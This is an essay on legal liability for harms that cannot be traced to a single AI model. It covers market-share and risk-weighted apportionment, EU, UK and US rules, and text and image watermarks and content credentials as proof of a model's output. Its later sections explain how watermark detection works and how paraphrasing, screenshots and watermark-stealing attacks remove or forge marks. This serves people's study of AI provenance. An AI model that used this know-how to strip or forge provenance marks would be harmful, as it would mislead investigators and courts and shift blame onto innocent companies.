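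Since the claim failed on its facts, the judges' views on liability do not bind other courts, as Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out. RWE (2025) described the case as a failed attempt to set a precedent. Dawn's *Pakistani farmers in long fight to make German firms pay* (2026) reports on another test, in which 39 farmers are suing RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials over losses in the 2022 floods. The farmers do not have to prove that a flood is coming, but they must link those floods to climate change.

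The Hamm court's reasoning can be used against a developer who argues that the town would have been just as confused without its model. If every false story added a little to the cost of the corrections, every model that wrote one contributed, and a large developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its share was small. But researchers can estimate RWE's emissions from the fuel it burned, and nobody has a comparable record of who produced the false stories.

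The court could also disregard the fact that RWE's power stations were lawful, because Lliuya was defending his property. The translators have no property at stake, so this part of the reasoning would not help them.

### European and British rules for AI

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission considered accidents with several possible causes, such as a shop's delivery robot injuring a pedestrian. The robot might have been defective, the shop might have missed an update, an employee might have overloaded the robot, or a hacker might have taken control. The group suggested that the shop should have to disprove the causes it is responsible for if, together, they are much more likely than the others. It also proposed that companies supplying parts of one system should be jointly liable when the victim cannot tell which part failed. Both proposals help a victim who knows which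 robot or system injured her.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability* (Noto La Diega and Bezerra, 2024) explains that it would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and let courts presume a link between a company's fault and the damage its AI did. But a claimant would still have had to prove that a particular system's output had harmed her. Noto La Diega and Bezerra thought the proposal too weak for unpredictable language models and wanted liability without fault. A claimant would then not have to prove carelessness, but she would still need to know whom to sue. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

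The EU's new rules on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. A court must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It must also presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

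These presumptions fill gaps in the evidence about a known product. If a patient's injury could equally have come from any of four chatbots, each has a 25% chance of being the cause, so she could hardly call any one of them the likely cause. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that the owner does not use only for work. It does not cover the translators' lost income or the town hall's spending on corrections.

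The directive could help the patients who got dangerous advice from one of several companies running the same open-weight model. They might be able to sue the model's developer as the maker of a defective component, without knowing which company's copy had answered them. But they would still have to know which model it was, and the directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity.

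In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, consulted until 13 February 2026 on a draft statement about how existing law applies to harm from AI. The statement does not bind courts or recommend reforms. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* reports the taskforce's view that liability for economic loss requires a special relationship, usually a contract. The taskforce also expects courts to struggle to establish why a system produced a given output. David McIlwaine, a lawyer at the firm, thinks judges may respond with new presumptions about evidence, but he is discussing the difficulty of explaining how a system works rather than of identifying which system caused the harm.

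None of the rules written for AI helps a claimant who cannot name the model, though the older rules on untraceable wrongdoers sometimes could. The town hall might do best in France, where courts have made both drug companies and hospitals prove that they did not cause the harm, and where the law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss. It would still have to prove that each developer it sued was careless and that the harmful stories came from one of them. If a person or an altered open-weight copy might have written the stories, even a French court would have little reason to make the developers prove that they did not cause the harm.

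## Whether AI models are interchangeable, and how to calculate each firm's share

Dividing a loss by market share makes sense only if the companies' products carry much the same risk. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that AI fits this approach well because a few giant companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some of the harm may take years to appear, as it did with DES. She gives AI-assisted gene editing as an example of slow harm. She also thinks the rule would encourage companies to keep track of what they release. She concedes, however, that courts have been reluctant to apply it to anything except DES.

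Her point about delay barely applies to the flooded town, where the false stories appeared within weeks and people can still read them. So the argument depends mostly on whether the models are alike.

### How similar the models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that different models give similar answers. It gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Software then scored how close in meaning the answers were. Different models' answers to the same request had average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models even used the same words, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising" to advertise phone cases.

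In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. When the team compared answers that expressed different ideas about the same topic, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared topic and format probably don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would have been.

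In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

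In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can fool people as well as models.

However, two models can make the same mistakes without making equally many. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates the two. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

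*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. The overlap can be at most 5%, which happens when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts. Even with this maximum overlap, the first model makes twice as many errors as the second.

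Gorbett and colleagues compared errors across 15 open-weight models, using both the models' internal activity and their written answers. With one method of reading internal activity, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%. Who made two models is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will both mislead people.

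### How much the models differ in risk

The company NewsGuard regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. In August 2025 ten leading chatbots repeated them 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported rates of 10% for Anthropic's Claude, 17% for Google's Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's Pi. If these rates measured the risk that matters in a lawsuit, each answer from Pi would count almost six times as much as one from Claude.

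The averages have since improved. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate across 11 chatbots at just over 28% in January 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use.

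Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. An average like this can support general causation, but a court would need each chatbot's error rate to divide a loss among the companies.

Models that perform similarly on ordinary questions can also differ widely when a question contains a false detail. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on the day's BBC news, using some questions with false details added. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that four leading models all scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. When the question contained a false detail, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%.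 Claude had the lowest rate of false claims in the 2025 audit but came third of the four here, so a model's risk depends on what people ask it to do.

Newer models still differ. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, found that Gemini 4 Neon gave wrong answers 3% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong 12% of the time and its successor, Fable 5.2, 6%. A court would need a rate for the version in use at the time, because one rate for the whole company could be off by a factor of two.

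Most of these tests measure how often a chatbot misleads someone who wants the truth. The people who flooded the town with lies wanted false content, so the relevant risk is how often a model produces it on request. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested something close to this in *Risky AI* by asking three voice assistants to read out false claims in the style of a radio broadcast. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time, Gemini Live 50%, and Amazon's Alexa+ never. If someone flooded the town with fake radio reports, a court that divided the damages by number of users would charge Amazon a share, even though Alexa+ produced no such broadcasts in the test.

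### What "fungible" should mean

American courts often refuse market share liability because the products are not fungible, meaning interchangeable. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) points out that judges use the word to mean that products do the same job, that they are impossible to tell apart, or that they are equally dangerous. The first two meanings help explain why a victim cannot name the manufacturer, but only equal danger makes sales a fair way to divide the damages. DES pills came in various shapes, sizes and colours, and some had lettering, but each milligram carried the same risk.

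AI models mostly resemble each other in what they can produce, which matters less for dividing liability than whether they carry the same risk. Several can write the same fake story, and a reader usually can't tell which one did. Lior's argument from similarity therefore explains why the town cannot name the developers, but it does not show that they should pay according to their size. The clearest exception is when companies run identical copies of one open-weight model, because those copies carry the same risk unless a company adds its own instructions or safeguards.

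Whether risk is equal also depends on the unit. Petrol companies' gallons contained between 2% and 15% MTBE, so they were not equally dangerous. A federal court still allowed a market share claim. Rostron notes that the risk is uniform if one counts MTBE instead of petrol. Another court refused to apply market share liability to benzene in petrol because the amount varied from zero to 5%. Rostron finds no clear standard for when courts will make such an adjustment.

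For the town, a false story is the equivalent of a gallon of MTBE. A fake notice about polling places does about the same damage whichever model wrote it, so a count of each model's false stories would already reflect the differences in safeguards. Without that count, a court has to start from how much people used each model.

### Users, revenue, tokens or API volume

In the DES cases, Washington's highest court told trial judges to count pills of the kind the mother had taken, if they knew the kind. Otherwise, as Rostron describes the ruling, the judges could compare total milligrams, revenue or some other reliable measure.

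AI companies have more varied customers than the DES makers did, so the choice of measure can matter more. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to Suzgun and colleagues. A count of weekly users gives equal weight to a person who asks for one recipe a week and a company that generates thousands of articles.

A court could instead count revenue or tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It could also count only the tokens that pass through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model automatically. The invented figures below show how much a firm's share can change depending on what is counted.

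| Measure | Developer A, mainly a consumer chatbot | Developer B, mainly business customers | Developer C, a cheap API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 800 million (80%) | 150 million (15%) | 50 million (5%) |
| Annual revenue | $20 billion (40%) | $25 billion (50%) | $5 billion (10%) |
| All tokens written in a month | 400 trillion (40%) | 350 trillion (35%) | 250 trillion (25%) |
| Tokens written through the API | 50 trillion (10%) | 250 trillion (50%) | 200 trillion (40%) |

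Suppose again that $200,000 of the town hall's spending on corrections is attributable to AI, and that the developers owe this amount between them. Developer A owes $160,000 if the court counts users and $20,000 if it counts API tokens. Developer C owes $10,000 if the court counts users and $80,000 if it counts tokens. Each company's lawyers could reasonably argue for the measure that favors their client.

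None of the four measures is right for every harm. Revenue understates the share of a firm whose model is cheap, because the model writes more text per dollar, and propagandists and clients replacing a translator have good reason to choose a cheap model. Token counts include code and any hidden reasoning a model writes before its answer, and different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. API volume includes automated campaigns but not stories that people copy from a chat window.

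The better approach is to count only the relevant kind of use, as Washington did for pills. For the translators, that would be the number of words each model translated for paying clients during the two years. For the town, it would be the number of news-style articles each model wrote in the weeks before the vote, in the language of the stories.

The risk also varies by language. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, the chatbots averaged 79% accuracy on Hindi news and 89% to 91% elsewhere, so an error rate measured in English would understate the errors in a Hindi-speaking town. Only the developers are likely to have figures this detailed, and if they kept no records, the court would have to use a cruder measure.

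### Models that nobody can count

None of these figures fully measures the use of open-weight models. A downloaded model may sit unused on a hobbyist's laptop or answer millions of questions for a company's customers, and people can share copies without downloading them again. The industry also looks less concentrated than Lior suggests, since Kim and colleagues mention one leaderboard that hosted over 2,000 models in 2025.

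A court can't calculate any firm's share without knowing how much people used open-weight copies. Suppose a developer accounts for 60% of the use that companies can measure. Its share of all use is 60% if nobody used open-weight copies, 36% if those copies account for 40% of all use, and 30% if they account for half. The developer would argue for a high estimate of open-weight use, and the town would struggle to disprove it.

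Even the number of separate models can be uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. The figure was 97% for two Meta models, one of which was built on the other. Before assigning two firms separate shares, a court would have to check whether they were selling the same model.

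Someone also has to answer for harm from altered copies of a model. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that when a customer strips out a model's safeguards, the original developer should bear less liability and the deployer or user more. This seems fair to the developer, but the person who altered the model may be anonymous or have no money. If open-weight copies wrote 40% of the AI stories and nobody can sue the people who ran them, the town recovers only $120,000 of its $200,000 under several liability.

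The same paper uses American law on cleaning up polluted land as a template. As it describes that law, each contributor owes its share unless it proves otherwise. A court could similarly presume that the original developer is responsible for every copy of its model, unless the developer proves that someone else's alterations caused the harm. But the developer usually can't see what people do with their copies, so it would often pay for harm that it couldn't prevent and couldn't prove someone else had caused. A presumption limited to unaltered copies would be easier to defend.

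### Weighting use by risk

Rostron's solution for products that are not equally dangerous is to adjust the shares instead of rejecting the claim. He calls this proportional share liability and treats market share as one version of it. (Rostron had worked on the claimants' side in some of the gun cases he discusses.)

The idea of adjusting market shares for product safety nearly succeeded in *Shackil v. Lederle*, the childhood vaccine case in New Jersey. Eli Lilly said that its vaccine caused fewer brain injuries than its rivals' vaccines, and the manufacturers kept records of such injuries. In the intermediate appeal court, Judge William Dreier proposed starting with each company's market share and reducing it if the company could prove that its product was safer. The state's highest court reversed the decision in 1989, partly because Lilly's product was different. Rostron objects that the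 adjustment was meant to deal with that difference. The court's other reasons were specific to vaccines, so the case does not rule out the idea for other products.

The calculation multiplies each company's use *u* by its risk *r*, and divides by the total for all companies:

share of company *i* = *u*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / (*u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*r*ₙ).

Suppose three developers have 60%, 30% and 10% of the relevant use, and their models produce falsehoods 10%, 30% and 50% of the time.

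| Developer | Use | Falsehood rate | Use × rate | Share | Part of a $200,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 10% | 6% | 30% | $60,000 |
| Y | 30% | 30% | 9% | 45% | $90,000 |
| Z | 10% | 50% | 5% | 25% | $50,000 |

If shares depended only on use, X would owe $120,000, Y $60,000 and Z $20,000. The adjustment halves the bill of the developer with the best safeguards and gives Z a reason to improve its own.

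The calculated shares are accurate only if the risk figures are. NPR asked each chatbot 30 questions. If X's model failed three of them, its measured rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 26%. X's share would then be anywhere from 15% to 53%, even if the other two rates were exactly right. A court's expert could easily ask the model 3,000 questions instead. That would shrink the margin of error on X's rate to about one percentage point and put X's share between 28% and 32%. The expert would need access to the version that was running at the time, which the developer may have withdrawn.

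People who want lies also look for a model that will write them, and asking more questions would not solve this problem. A campaigner whom X's model refuses nine times out of ten will soon try Z's. Z's model could then have written far more than 25% of the stories, even if it accounts for only 10% of ordinary use.

Rostron suggests a method for guns that avoids this. If investigators can trace some of the injuries to particular manufacturers, a court can use those injuries to divide liability for the rest. Each manufacturer's share would then reflect how often criminals chose its guns. The town could use this method only if someone could identify which model generated each story in a sample.

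The formula also counts falsehoods that no reasonable care would have prevented. Suppose the best available safeguards would still have left a falsehood rate of 8%. Carelessness then accounts for 2 percentage points of X's rate, 22 of Y's and 42 of Z's. Multiplied by share of use, these come to 1.2%, 6.6% and 4.2%, which add up to 12%, compared with 20% for all falsehoods. If the developers owe only for falsehoods due to carelessness, X pays $12,000, Y $66,000 and Z $42,000, and the town bears the remaining $80,000. This version fits negligence law better, though the experts would have to agree on what the best safeguards could achieve.

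If X was not careless, the town's claim against the other developers could fail. Rostron notes that American courts generally require wrongdoing by every company that might have caused the injury. The English asbestos rule allows claims even when some of the possible sources were innocent. That rule seems better for AI, since a court can leave X's share unpaid.

The Restatement doubts that risk-adjusted shares would be worth the trouble, because even ordinary market shares are expensive to work out. Rostron replies that courts should accept a reasonable approximation. His argument is stronger for AI than for most of the products he discusses, because an expert can test a model thousands of times without hurting anyone. But he accepts that no formula helps people if, besides not knowing who made the product, they face serious doubt about what caused their injury. That excludes the translators,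 who cannot show which of them lost work to AI.

### When any model would have done

Even if the court knows which model each client used, each firm can still object that the translators would have lost their work without its model. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, translate equally well, and 100 translators lose their work because clients use the models instead. If X had never existed, the clients would have used Y or Z, and the same 100 translators would have lost their work. The same is true of Y and Z. Each model's marginal effect, the difference that removing it would make, is therefore zero, and the three effects add up to zero even though 100 translators lost their work.

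Economists often divide a joint result with the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could arrive. Here, the first model to arrive causes all 100 job losses, because it can serve every client, and the later ones add none. There are six possible orders (XYZ, XZY, YXZ, YZX, ZXY and ZYX), and each model comes first in two of them. Each model's average contribution is therefore (100 + 100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6, or about 33 jobs, a third of the total.

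The method also works for partial substitutes. Suppose any of the three models could have taken 80 of the jobs, but only X could have taken the other 20. Removing X would save 20 jobs, and removing Y or Z would save none. The Shapley value gives X the 20 jobs that depend on it and a third of the other 80, which makes about 47. Y and Z get about 27 each, and the three shares add up to 100.

This would be an odd way to divide damages. If the models are perfect substitutes, each of the three developers owes a third, even if clients used X for 60% of the work and Z for 10%. A developer whose model nobody used would also owe a third, because its model could have done the work. Shares also depend on how many substitutes exist. If 97 more equally good models appear, the share owed by X's developer falls from a third to 1%, however many clients still use X.

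Courts ask which product someone actually used, not whether another product would have caused the same harm. In the DES cases, the question was whose pills the mother had taken. No manufacturer escaped liability on the ground that, had it never existed, many of its customers would have received another company's pills and suffered the same injuries. Under the same approach, a developer whose model wrote a false story could not defend itself by showing that a careless rival's model would have written it instead.

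The answer changes if the campaigners would have written the story themselves. In that case the loss it caused would have happened anyway, and a court should subtract such losses before dividing the rest among the firms.

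## Watermarks and signed records as proof of which model produced something

Sampling the town's false stories would reveal each developer's share only if someone could tell which model wrote them. Two tools might make that possible. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the output itself, which a detector with the right key can find. Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a file that state how someone made and edited it. (Output that carries neither calls for other methods, such as comparing writing patterns or searching company logs.)

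### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a watermark that uses this freedom. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding text to split the model's vocabulary in two. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The software then slightly raises the scores of the tokens in one part, so the model picks them more often than chance would predict. Because the split changes at every step, a reader sees no overused words.

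To test a text, the detector uses the key to recreate every split and counts the favoured tokens. If the text has *T* tokens and the favoured part is a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary, an unmarked text should contain about *γT* favoured tokens by luck. The detector compares this with the number it found, *G*:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The detector classifies the text as watermarked if *z* is above a threshold set in advance (*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, 2026).

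Suppose a watermark favours half the vocabulary at each token, and a detector counts 130 favoured tokens in a false story of 200 tokens. An unmarked text would have about 100 on average, so *z* is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high.

The formula is an approximation. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the real rate of false alarms was consistently higher than the formula implies, which puts the accused company at a disadvantage. For this example, an exact calculation gives about one in 75,000, or 133 in 10 million. Repeated phrases can raise the rate further, because the detector may count the same lucky word several times.

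A false alarm rate is the chance that an unmarked text looks marked. It is easily confused with what a court needs to know, which is the chance that a text that looks marked came from the model. Suppose an investigator tests 10 million web pages, 1,000 of which came from the model. The detector flags those 1,000 and about 110 others, so about a tenth of the flagged pages are false alarms. If the investigator tests only the town's 500 false stories, the chance of any false alarm is about 1 in 180. The town's expert should therefore choose the stories before testing them.

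Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer texts. If 65% of the tokens are favoured, a story of 100 tokens has a *z* of 3, a score that about one in 740 unmarked texts would match. At 400 tokens, *z* is 6, which about one in a billion would match. A notice that a polling place has moved may be only a sentence or two long. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average *z* above 5 with as few as 35 tokens in some tests, but a stronger watermark can make the writing worse.

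Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a key and the last few words replace the random number that would otherwise decide between words such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark can't be applied where only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. A made-up news story allows many word choices, so it should carry a stronger watermark than computer code or a list of facts.

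### Who can run the test

Detecting the watermark requires a key, and the company that holds it may be the defendant. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that nobody else can confirm the result.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm Claude's watermark without the key. The test asked a model to write a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits, because a watermark should shift the choice when the preceding digits change. Ten versions of the test found no such shift in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks. A redesigned version found a shift in Fable and much smaller ones in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An open-weight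 model without a watermark also showed a shift of about the same size.

The town would therefore need access to the company's detector. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, that detector was open in December 2026 to regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers, among others. This list includes the local newspaper but doesn't clearly include a losing candidate. During a lawsuit, a claimant could also ask the judge to order the company to run the test or let a neutral expert run it.

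A defendant would find it hard to dispute a positive result from its own watermark detector. A negative result is less convincing, because the defendant benefits from it and the watermark may have degraded.

### Whether the mark identifies the model

Some marks identify the company whose AI was used, while others show only that AI was involved. A text watermark can identify the company without containing its name, because each company has its own key. A match with Anthropic's key points to Anthropic, but Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from a rival's model. To find the source of a text, an investigator may therefore have to try every company's detector in turn.

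A match with Anthropic's key may not identify the version of Claude. Anthropic lists 19 models that now carry the watermark, and describes a match only as a sign that Claude was probably involved. That is enough to decide which company to sue, but may not be enough to weight shares of liability by risk, since error rates differ between versions. Puccetti (2026) notes in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, that some techniques hide a longer message in the text, which could include a version number.

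The watermark also can't distinguish writing from heavy editing. Claude's translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word, even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release they had drafted could carry an AI signature. If a campaigner in the flooded town wrote a lie in one language and had a model translate it, the mark would show that the model helped spread the lie, but not whether the model invented it. If one model drafted a story and another translated it, the detectors would probably find only the translator's watermark.

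### Marks in images and video

SynthID also has versions for pictures, sound and video. For a picture, one neural network changes the pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and a second network learns to recognise the changes even after someone has cropped or compressed the file. For a video, the software marks each frame. A picture has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does, and small changes to the pixels do not alter the picture's meaning.

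techyes (2026) reports that OpenAI has started putting Google's SynthID watermarks on images its products generate. A shared technique makes detection simpler, but it identifies the source only if each company has a separate key or hidden message. Otherwise the watermark would show only that an image came from one of the companies using SynthID, and the claimant would be like a person who cannot prove which of two hunters shot them.

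### How content credentials work

Most companies that sign their files follow an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When an AI company's system creates a picture, its software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The software puts the hash in a record with statements about how the file was made, such as the tool's name and the date. The company then signs the record with a private key that only it holds.

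Anyone can check the record without a secret key. The checking program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the company's public key to verify the signature and a certificate to confirm that the key belongs to the company. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, that program adds its own signed record, which refers to the earlier one. A checker can follow these records back to the original, and an unrecorded change produces a hash that does not match.

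The signature proves who made the statements and that the file has not changed since, but not that the statements are true. The signer decides how much they reveal. Claude's credential records that Claude made or processed the file and contains nothing about the user.

A valid credential is better proof of origin than a watermark, because nobody can fake the signature without the private key and there is no false alarm rate to dispute. But the credential is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot does not capture it, and converting or re-saving the file can remove it. The resulting picture looks exactly like one that never had a credential, so the claimant cannot show that one was lost. Plain text pasted into a web page has nowhere to store a credential.

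### What social media platforms do with the label

Even when the AI company signs a file, a platform may discard the record or not display it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. The same month the publication *Indicator* reported that several platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of 516 test posts of AI-generated images and videos. Google and Meta had missed some made with their own tools.

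These tests measured what viewers could see, but a claimant could also use a credential that viewers never saw. A platform may delete the credential from the public copy but keep the original upload, or read the credential and store its contents. A court could order the platform to hand over either record, and Section 230 would not excuse it from giving evidence.

### How often marks disappear

Editing weakens a text watermark gradually. Suppose an editor replaces half of the 200 tokens in the example. The untouched half still has 65 favoured tokens, and the new half has about 50 by chance. That makes 115, and *z* falls from 4.2 to 2.1, a score that one unmarked text in 59 would reach. In practice the loss is larger, because replacing a token also changes which tokens count as favoured after it.

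Opper's *EU AI Act Article 50*, a software company's guide, reports a detection rate for SynthID text of 99.8% when the output is untouched and about half after moderate paraphrasing. It also cites work published in 2026 in which detection fell below 30% for every method tested after a complete rewrite. These figures are second-hand, and a court would want the original experiments, but it is not in dispute that rewriting makes watermarks harder to detect. Anthropic accepts that light editing will probably leave its watermark in place and that replacing every word will remove it.

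Image watermarks survive ordinary handling better. OpenAI combined them with signed credentials because a watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the credential. But Kassis and Hengartner (2025), computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, deliberately attacked image watermarks and brought detection below half for even the most resistant ones they attempted to remove.

If marks disappear, a sample understates the company's share of the stories. Let *d* be the fraction of sampled stories in which a company's detector finds its mark, *r* the fraction of its marks that survive, and *f* the false alarm rate. The company's true share is then

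*s* = (*d* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

which is close to *d*/*r* when false alarms are rare. Suppose the town tests 400 false stories and finds one company's mark in 40 of them, or 10%. If every mark survived, the company wrote 10% of the stories. If half survived, it wrote 20%, and if only 30% did, it wrote a third. The town would have to prove how heavily the campaigners edited their stories, and the company would say hardly at all. Without the correction, a company with a fragile watermark would pay less than a rival whose mark lasts.

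### Marks that point to the wrong company

A false mark can also frame an innocent firm. Puccetti found a trade-off between text marks that are hard to remove and those that are hard to forge. A mark that survives editing also survives when someone changes a harmless text into a harmful one, so the harmful text still points to the original provider. A mark that nobody can forge, such as a digital signature, is easy to remove. Using both does not fully solve the problem, because someone can remove the signature and then alter the text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) forged several published text watermarks in most of their attempts, without the keys.

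Forgeries are more dangerous to a defendant than ordinary false alarms. False alarms are rare and fall on companies at random, whereas a forger can aim every fake at the same company. If 5 in 100 marked stories were forgeries, each marked story would still have a 95% chance of being genuine, so a company that only pointed out that forgery is possible would probably lose. It would need evidence that someone had forged the mark, which its own records of what the model wrote might supply, if it kept any.

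I think a watermark match is good evidence that a company's model handled a longer text, especially when the same mark appears in many stories from one campaign. It is weaker evidence about a particular sentence, which a person may have added later. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, as DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) points out, and for the same reason it doesn't clear a company whose model may have written it.

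### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, and fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The rules also cover open-source systems.

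The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is voluntary, but about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Signatories normally mark content with both signed metadata and a watermark, but plain text needs only a watermark, and very short texts are exempt. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata.

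The code does not require the mark to identify its source. It encourages signatories to record the name of the system and the company, and allows them to add the model and its version. The Commission's guidelines of July 2026, which do not bind courts, confirm that providers need not keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed (European Commission, 2026). WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, had objected to a draft that made this history optional, arguing that the draft confused information about the system with private information about the user. The criticism is fair, because a version number reveals nothing about the person who typed the request and would help a claimant a good deal.

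Other parts of the code could help claimants more than its drafters may have intended. Anyone who tests a text can ask for a signed record of the result, with the time and a hash of the text, which would make it harder to dispute later what the detector found. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. One way is to put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, which would usually reveal the company too. A signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one recognises old marks, and one that closes down without a replacement must give its detector to the authorities. Many DES daughters lost their evidence when drug companies disappeared, and this rule should prevent some similar losses.

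California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. Where feasible, the disclosure must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. The companies must also offer a free detection tool. The Act does not cover text. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Only public authorities can sue under it, for $5,000 per violation, but a victim could still use the disclosure as evidence in her own claim.

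China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that might mislead people, and hidden metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

| Rule | Applies from | Content | Must the mark identify the company? | Must it identify the system or model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Text, images, audio, video | No, the code only encourages it | No |
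| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio, video | Yes | Yes, the system's name and version |
| China's labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video | Yes, by name or code | No |

The EU only encourages platforms to preserve the marks. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and show provenance data and forbid them to knowingly strip it. China already requires platforms to check the metadata and label what they find.

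None of this would have helped the flooded town much if the campaign took place before August 2026. For a later campaign, the town would depend mostly on the EU's rules, because the campaign's stories are text. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, partly because it can't reliably limit the mark to Europe. Google already marked most of its AI text by August 2026, while OpenAI had announced plans to mark text but had not given a date, according to Information Age.

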